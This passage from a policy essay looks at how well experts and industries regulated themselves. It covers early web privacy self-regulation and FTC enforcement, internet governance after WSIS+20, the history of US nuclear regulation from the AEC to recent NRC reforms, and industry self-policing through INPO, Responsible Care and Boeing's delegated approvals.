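| FTC, 1998 | 674 | 92% | 14% | Not measured (2% had a comprehensive policy) |
| Georgetown, 1999 | 361 | 93% | 66% | 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 | 97% | 88% | 20% |

The percentages in the last column for 1999 and 2000 cover only sites that collected personal information. The rise in published statements also looks larger than it was, because the 1998 sample included many obscure sites, while the 2000 sample covered only those with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Among the busiest sites, the share that published something about privacy still rose from 71% in 1998 to 100% in 2000, but only 42% of the busiest sites in 2000 at least partly met all four principles.

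Enforcement was weaker still. The main private method was the "seal", a badge that a site could display if it agreed to follow a programme's rules and submit to its checks. Only 8% of sites in the 2000 sample displayed one. The surveys measured published statements, so they could not show whether companies kept their promises.

In 1999 the FTC told Congress that a law was not yet necessary. In May 2000 it voted three to two to ask Congress to make the four principles binding on commercial sites. Orson Swindle, who dissented, said the majority had given too little credit to the industry's progress and had not weighed the costs of a law.

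Congress passed no such law. Timothy Muris, who became the FTC's chairman in 2001, thought it was too early for one and preferred to enforce existing rules. The FTC could already pursue companies for deceiving consumers, so it acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies. This gave companies a reason to write vague policies, because a company that promises little can rarely be in breach of its policy. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, but in 2025 the United States still had no comprehensive federal one.

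Congress could evidently act quickly on survey evidence when it wanted to, as it did on children's privacy. The FTC's 1998 survey also covered 212 sites aimed at children and found that 89% collected personal information from them, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control. Within months Congress passed a law requiring parental consent before sites collected data from children under 13.

The seals did not make up for the missing law. The best known came from TRUSTe, which Barlow's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had helped to start. In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out its annual check of companies displaying its seal. TRUSTe settled the case. The private scheme had gone seven years without correcting the failure before a government agency found it.

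### Did light rules help the internet grow?

Defenders of the 1997 policy reply that tighter rules would have done more harm than good. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) credits much of the internet's rapid growth to light regulation and the freedom to launch services without permission. It also admits that fraud, security failures and digital monopolies later called for more targeted rules. One of its main examples is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Section 230 is a good example of helpful policy, but it took an act of Congress to create it.

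The share of people using the internet did rise, from just over 15% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). It is harder to credit weak privacy rules with this growth, because Europe had a general data-protection law from the 1990s and Europeans also went online in huge numbers.

The defenders have better evidence on advertising. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011) that after European countries restricted the tracking of web users, banner advertisements there became about 65% less effective at getting people to say they would buy a product. A strict American law in 2000 might well have slowed companies that relied on advertising, and some free services might never have appeared. Whether the added privacy would have been worth those losses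 depends on how much people value it, which neither engineers nor economists can decide for them.

### Multistakeholder governance since 2025

The main multistakeholder governance body outside the name system is the Internet Governance Forum. Governments created it at a UN summit in 2005, when they could not agree whether to take control of the internet's central resources away from the United States. Anyone can take part in its annual meeting, but the forum cannot make binding decisions.

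On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed WSIS+20, its 20-year review of that summit. It made the forum permanent and declared that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". CircleID's *WSIS+20* counts 51 references to stakeholders and the multistakeholder approach in the text, against 22 in the 2005 agreement. But governments excluded everyone else from the final negotiations, and even an advisory group meant to link them with other stakeholders could not attend as a silent observer.

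Some governments, including Russia and several developing countries, wanted states to negotiate recommendations in a separate track within the forum. Supporters of the forum refused, and the two sides compromised on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else may participate. Developing countries have a serious complaint that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly make the decisions that affect them (Global Partners Digital, 2025). An open meeting doesn't fix that if the important choices are made elsewhere or if people can't afford to attend.

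The forum will hold its first meeting as a permanent body in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, and the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, reported that organisers expect over 9,000 participants. The forum's long-term funding is uncertain. The review left it for a later proposal, and the UN's regular budget fell from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*.

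Some governments still seek a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which only states can vote. Many engineers distrust it, partly because it long opposed TCP/IP. Proposals for its November 2026 conference in Doha covered the security of the name system and the management of internet identifiers. After the conference ended on 27 November, CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that the ITU's closing announcement left out how governments had resolved these proposals, and that only authorised users could read the provisional text.

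## Did nuclear power's promoters keep their promises?

The internet's engineers had a public sponsor that mostly left technical decisions to them. America's nuclear experts were much closer to the state, working for or under contract to an agency that both promoted and licensed reactors. Their record is therefore evidence about expert rule inside government, and only weak evidence about how companies behave without supervision. But private builders share the central problem, which is that the people judging a technology's safety also want it to succeed.

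### The scientists who wanted civilian control

Some of the first nuclear experts campaigned to put civilian officials in charge of nuclear technology. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May–Johnson bill, which War Department advisers had helped to write. The bill would have given a commission sole custody of nuclear materials, plants and technical information, and allowed military officers to hold the commission's top posts in some circumstances. Scientists who broke its security rules would have faced a $100,000 fine and years in prison.

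The bill's sponsor in the House allowed one day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that Leo Szilard and other physicists from the bomb project went to Washington to demand more hearings, and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists with a small office and one secretary. They were partly defending their own work, since secrecy would have kept them from sharing results, but scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge also complained that the new commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism". However, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

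Truman withdrew his support, and in August 1946 he signed a law creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Only one of its first five members was a physicist. The scientists had won civilian control, but the law still imposed heavy secrecy and gave the government a near-monopoly on the technology.

### A promoter that wrote the safety rules

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. The same law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from it, while the agency went on making weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judged that a single agency could not do all three jobs. They were historians at the AEC's successor, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would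 stop nuclear power before it got started.

A company needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later, so it could start building before settling every safety question. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviewed each application before the commissioners decided on it.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, let slip to a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking.

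The commissioners approved a "conditional" permit that August by three votes to one. The company still had to resolve the doubts before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily have issued it, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to show the ACRS report to the governor of Michigan. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though the containment held.

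Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the main outside check on the AEC. It was furious about the AEC's secrecy, and in 1957 it made the agency publish ACRS reports and hold public hearings on applications. But many of its members wanted reactors built faster, and they threatened to have the government build them if companies were too slow.

### Cheap power and the liability cap

In September 1954 Strauss predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock call this a flight of fancy that neither the AEC nor the industry shared, because companies knew that reactors would be expensive to build, so it would be unfair to hold every nuclear engineer to the remark. But the AEC's own forecast was also too high. In 1962 it told President Kennedy that nuclear plants might provide up to half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. That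 year they made up about an eighth of capacity and produced a fifth of the electricity.

The AEC was more candid about accidents, at least at first. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident its analysts could imagine at a typical reactor. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but the agency admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Joint Committee asked for new estimates in 1964, expecting better results. Reactors had grown, however, and the new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, which gives both sets of figures.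 The AEC kept the new estimates from the public until 1973.

Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, though this was more than they offered any other industry. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price–Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. That cap equalled 8% of the property damage in the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover.

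The companies could have sincerely believed a disaster was very unlikely, since a firm may refuse even a tiny chance of ruin. Congress could also vote more money after an accident. But the cap left much of the remaining risk with people living near the plants, and nobody had asked for their consent.

### The emergency cooling hearings

In the 1960s manufacturers began selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts (MW), although nobody had operated one much larger than 200 MW. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%.

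A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in whatever the fuel released. At the urging of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force, which reported in 1967 that molten fuel might breach the containment. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with fresh water and which engineers had done little to test.

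In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let its water escape through a break, and then injected emergency cooling water. Steam blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The test cast doubt on the calculations that engineers had used to show that real emergency systems would work. It didn't prove that those systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model's pipes were laid out differently.

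The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee. It had already diverted money from this kind of research to breeder reactors. In June 1971 it issued interim rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called them vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's reservations.

The AEC then held public hearings, which took 135 days in 1972 and 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. Its experts contradicted one another in front of reporters. The final rule made only modest changes, such as lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. In late 1978, a larger test reactor ran this kind of experiment with nuclear fuel, and the fuel stayed cooler than the cautious official models had predicted. The engineers had probably been right about the equipment, but they had given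 people good reason to distrust them by hiding awkward results.

Outsiders corrected several of the AEC's other decisions. In 1971 a federal court ruled that its narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". The agency announced plans to bury waste in a Kansas salt mine before thoroughly surveying the geology, and had to abandon them after the state geologist and other scientists objected. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the agency's radiation limits could cause thousands of extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated, and plants were already releasing far less than the rules allowed, but the AEC still proposed cutting permitted emissions to about a hundredth of the old level.

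Critics said the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the industry it also promoted. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Nixon had wanted a separate regulator largely because he hoped it would license plants faster during the oil crisis.

### The Rasmussen study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident, which WASH-740 had not settled. His team used fault trees. An analyst starts with a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The analyst then combines the probabilities of these faults to estimate the probability of the failure. The estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misses an important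 combination, or treats two faults as independent when one event could cause both. Such an event occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to electrical cables and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including its backups.

Rasmussen's final report came out that October. He put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the worst case, which he thought would happen once in a billion reactor-years, radiation would kill 3,300 people quickly and cause 45,000 extra cancers.

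The NRC's published summary compared 100 reactors with other hazards, such as fires and dam failures, and concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. But it counted only deaths soon after an accident, which excluded most cancer deaths. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised Rasmussen's method but found that he had understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

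On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted, and roughly 144,000 people left the area. The containment held, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but the Three Mile Island accident was caused by a small fault that human error made worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Afterward, the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and the industry set up its own inspectorate.

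Five large power reactors have suffered severe meltdowns (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima) in around 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is five times Rasmussen's central estimate but within his upper limit of one in 2,000. The comparison is rough, because he studied American designs, Chernobyl's design was very different, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

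### Why reactors became so expensive

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515 MW Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it an economic breakthrough. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped it would attract other customers. It did, and utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on fixed-price contracts before they stopped offering them.

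The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which opened in 1975, cost $766 million for 1,620 MW, or about $473 per kilowatt. After adjusting for inflation, that was still roughly twice Oyster Creek's price. By 1983 a new plant would cost a utility $2–3 billion and take 12 to 14 years, according to an assessment quoted in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992). The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their builders' estimates, excluding interest. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

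Nuclear executives blamed regulation. One described licensing as "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" run by people with no economic discipline. Regulators did change requirements while plants were under construction, and redoing finished work is very expensive. But many of the changes resulted from the companies' decision to sell large reactors before anyone had experience with them. In 1985, *Forbes* put more of the blame on utilities, calling the American programme the largest managerial disaster in business history.

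In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation may still have contributed to the indirect costs, because new rules also create work for engineers and supervisors.

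Comparisons between countries offer some evidence about why reactor costs rose. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs had risen much less in France than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. France and South Korea also regulate reactors, but in each country a dominant state-backed utility built standard designs repeatedly. The American combination of dozens of utilities, many designs and changing rules probably raised costs more than regulation alone would have.

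### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg, the Oak Ridge director who had championed technological fixes, thought the harder problem was how long nuclear power would need looking after. In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain" with society.

Weinberg argued that breeder reactors could provide almost unlimited energy with very little pollution. But their contents and wastes would stay dangerous for longer than governments usually last, so somebody would have to guard them without interruption. In a statement reproduced by the blog Nuclear Green (2010), he said this would require "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. He had in mind a permanent body of experts, which he compared to the military "priesthood" that prevented the accidental use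 of nuclear weapons. He accepted that the experts could take part in society's decision about whether to accept this bargain but could not dictate it.

A permanent expert body has to tolerate its own dissenters, and Weinberg's career is a discouraging example. His concerns about reactor safety had put him at odds with the AEC and with Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the Joint Committee. Wadsworth (2008) reports in *Alvin M. Weinberg* that late in 1972 the company that ran Oak Ridge for the AEC told him he was being fired.

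Weinberg also came to doubt that the odds of a meltdown were low enough. His *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, written before Three Mile Island, applied Rasmussen's figure of one chance in 20,000 per reactor per year to a world with 10,000 reactors. Those odds may satisfy the owner of a single plant, but with 10,000 plants there would be a meltdown every two years on average. He thought the public would not accept that rate, wherever the accidents happened.

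In *Nuclear Energy* (summer 1979), Weinberg admitted that he had been "comfortable" with the industry's record until Three Mile Island and that Rasmussen had probably underestimated human error. He now criticised the industry's structure. Of the 41 utilities with nuclear plants, 27 had only one reactor, which gave them little chance to learn from their own mistakes. A plant superintendent earned about $40,000 a year, while a transatlantic Boeing 747 pilot earned $100,000. Weinberg wanted to cluster reactors on isolated sites, each run by a strong organisation with better-paid, elite staff.

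Weinberg couldn't decide whether those organisations should be public or private. He thought a public one might put safety ahead of cost, but public authorities seemed to him "harder to regulate than private ones". He had spent decades at a laboratory that contractors ran for a public authority, the AEC. He still supported nuclear power, although he conceded that making it acceptable might make it too expensive to compete.

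### Collusion at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people, and in July 2012 it called the disaster "manmade" and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

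The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated it. The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant, but the regulators had not made the company fix the problem. Regulators had also told the operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. The commission described this as regulatory capture.

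In his introduction to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits of obedience. Critics objected that this excused the individuals who had made the decisions. Another Japanese utility, Tohoku Electric, had decided differently. It built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on the extra height. The reactors there shut down safely. Good engineering judgement existed in the industry, but no independent authority forced TEPCO to act on it at Fukushima. In September 2012, Japan replaced its regulator with one outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

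### Deaths compared with coal

Nuclear power's promoters did deliver a power source that kills far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.07. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Our World in Data, a research group linked to Oxford University, later put nuclear power at 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

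Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely because scientists disagree about the effects of very low doses of radiation. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues published a high estimate, projecting about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors have produced, those deaths add 0.16 per terawatt-hour, so coal would still be more than 100 times as deadly as nuclear power.

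Reactor accidents also force people from their homes. More than 150,000 had to leave after Fukushima, and the stress of moving killed many elderly patients. But caution about reactors also leads to deaths if it keeps coal plants running longer. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Weinberg warned in 1979 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might raise sea levels and turn grasslands into deserts. The promoters' general claim about safety has held up much better than their forecasts of cost.

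### The NRC since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had separated promotion from safety regulation in 1974 because the Atomic Energy Commission had done the two jobs badly together. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

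The new rules came quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the most consequential in a generation. In September the NRC proposed a further overhaul, covering existing plants as well as new ones. In October it announced the first major reactor rule completed under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The rule now lets companies support an application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) has tested. Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety.

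In November the NRC narrowed the work of the ACRS, the committee that had doubted the Detroit reactor in 1956. The committee will concentrate on the issues that matter most for safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, which makes sense for designs that its members have already examined. But deciding what counts as novel is difficult. In the 1960s manufacturers treated their much larger reactors as scaled-up versions of familiar ones, and the ACRS was the first to warn that the containment might not hold.

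## When has an industry policed itself well?

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which is probably the most admired example of an industry policing itself. Chemical companies tried something similar in the 1980s with much poorer results, and the American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees approve parts of an aircraft model that later crashed twice. All three industries had plenty of expertise, so expertise alone can't explain why INPO did better.

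### How INPO inspects a plant

A founder of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that by May 1979 many in the industry saw they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and INPO opened that December. Most of its directors are chief executives of utilities, which fund it according to how many reactors they own.

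*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It avoided checklists, which encourage box-ticking. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they were inspecting.

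INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would have triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Every year INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. One executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

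The grades also affected insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage through a company they jointly owned, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer could look at the grades in INPO's offices, and it charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage unless it arranged equivalent oversight, and none ever left.

INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke a licence, but the NRC can, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the NRC required its inspectors stationed at plants to read INPO's evaluations but barred them from keeping copies or using them as a basis for regulatory action.

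INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that INPO gathers data on equipment, power output and incidents, and that utilities can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

### Why each utility depended on the worst one

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why utilities accepted all this. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives realised that another bad accident anywhere might turn the public and the NRC against every reactor in the country. A company could not protect itself just by running its own plants well, so it had a selfish reason to help a badly run competitor improve, or to embarrass its managers.

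The blogger Jack Devanney puts more weight on the Price–Anderson Act, the law that limits liability for nuclear accidents. Since 1975 it has required all reactor owners to contribute if one of them has a very costly accident, which made them each other's insurers. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, a tiny amount compared with the value of a plant, so fear of closure was probably the stronger motive.

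### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sent more inspectors, met the company's managers and wrote letters. One of its assessments listed 431 shortfalls, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company that staff would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for errors by its operators.

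None of this was enough. On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The notice attributes the order to the report of sleeping operators, though the oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting it.

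INPO had more influence over what happened next. It convened a panel of industry experts, who condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. The reactors stayed closed for more than two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's costs at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

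INPO had known about the problems at Peach Bottom for 27 months before the NRC shut the plant down, and its letters had not solved them. Executives lost their jobs over INPO's criticism only after the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money. People in the industry still took the case as proof that INPO had real power.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American reactors ran better after 1979. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 91% in 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Output isn't a measure of safety, but a plant with frequent faults rarely runs at full power for long.

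It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and the GAO counted roughly 6,000 NRC inspections a year in the early 1980s. Financial incentives also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors produced about 10% more after states deregulated electricity and large companies bought up single plants. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outside researchers can't check whether plants improved after a bad one.

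There is some direct evidence of INPO's competence. In 1982 the NRC cut back one of its programmes of special inspections because its staff found INPO's evaluations similar but more comprehensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspectorate can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Confidentiality also kept some safety warnings from the public. Over two years around 1990, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned utilities privately. INPO's officials argued that publishing their reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. The GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices even when INPO had already warned utilities, but it didn't ask INPO to publish its reports.

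### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner was holding in the pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

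The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the corrosion of the reactor's lid. Utilities had been reporting this kind of corrosion for over 30 years. In 1990 the plant's owner considered cutting openings to make the lid easier to inspect. It dropped the idea in 1992, revived it in 1994, and then deferred it at least 11 times. Its engineering budget fell by almost 60% in ten years, after inflation. In 2000 staff saw red deposits at the lid. The next year one of the owner's engineers ended a talk about earlier corrosion at the plant with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!", because red or brown deposits mean that steel is corroding.

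In 1993 an association of companies with reactors of the same type assured the NRC that routine inspections would catch leaks in time. The NRC accepted this, but the association never checked whether its members did the inspections properly. In late 2001 the NRC was preparing to order a shutdown by 31 December so that the nozzles could be examined, but it let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general said that staff had been worried largely about the owner's finances, and the NRC's chairman rejected this, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had considered the owner a good performer and so had inspected it less.

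INPO's teams must have visited during the years when the lid was corroding, and they did not get the problem fixed either. In 1994 the NRC had compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them "in substantial agreement". But two inspectors add much less protection if they share the same assumptions. If each misses one fault in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, compared with one in ten when they always miss the same faults.

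### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also had a disaster that damaged every company's reputation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, an approach one of the association's board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

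King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether such self-regulation worked. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

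Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. This could be because members were a different kind of company, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. In that comparison, the gap was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to +0.01). The results are fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up most among non-members.

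King and Lenox suggested that companies could join for the good publicity and then make little effort, since no outsider would check. They also noted that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that the programme covered more than emissions.

That second caveat turned out to matter. In two 2013 studies using data from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined. They found in one that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, and in the other that it reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, a fall of more than two-thirds. The results may differ because explosions make the news and hurt every chemical company, while most routine emissions go unnoticed. That explanation would fit Rees's account of nuclear power, but they didn't test it in either study.

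The association tightened the programme after 2000. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a new security code already required outside verification. The association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. All three studies used data from before these changes, so they can't show whether certification helped. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes often use outside checks, but this general observation doesn't measure what the auditors achieved here.

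### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' engineers to approve technical work on its behalf, because it can't employ enough specialists. For decades this seemed to work. American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, despite far more flights. In 2011 *Changing Business as Usual* called the arrangement "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts".

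However, the FAA had recently changed how these engineers were appointed and supervised. It used to appoint them itself, and they reported directly to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected them and managed them in its own unit.

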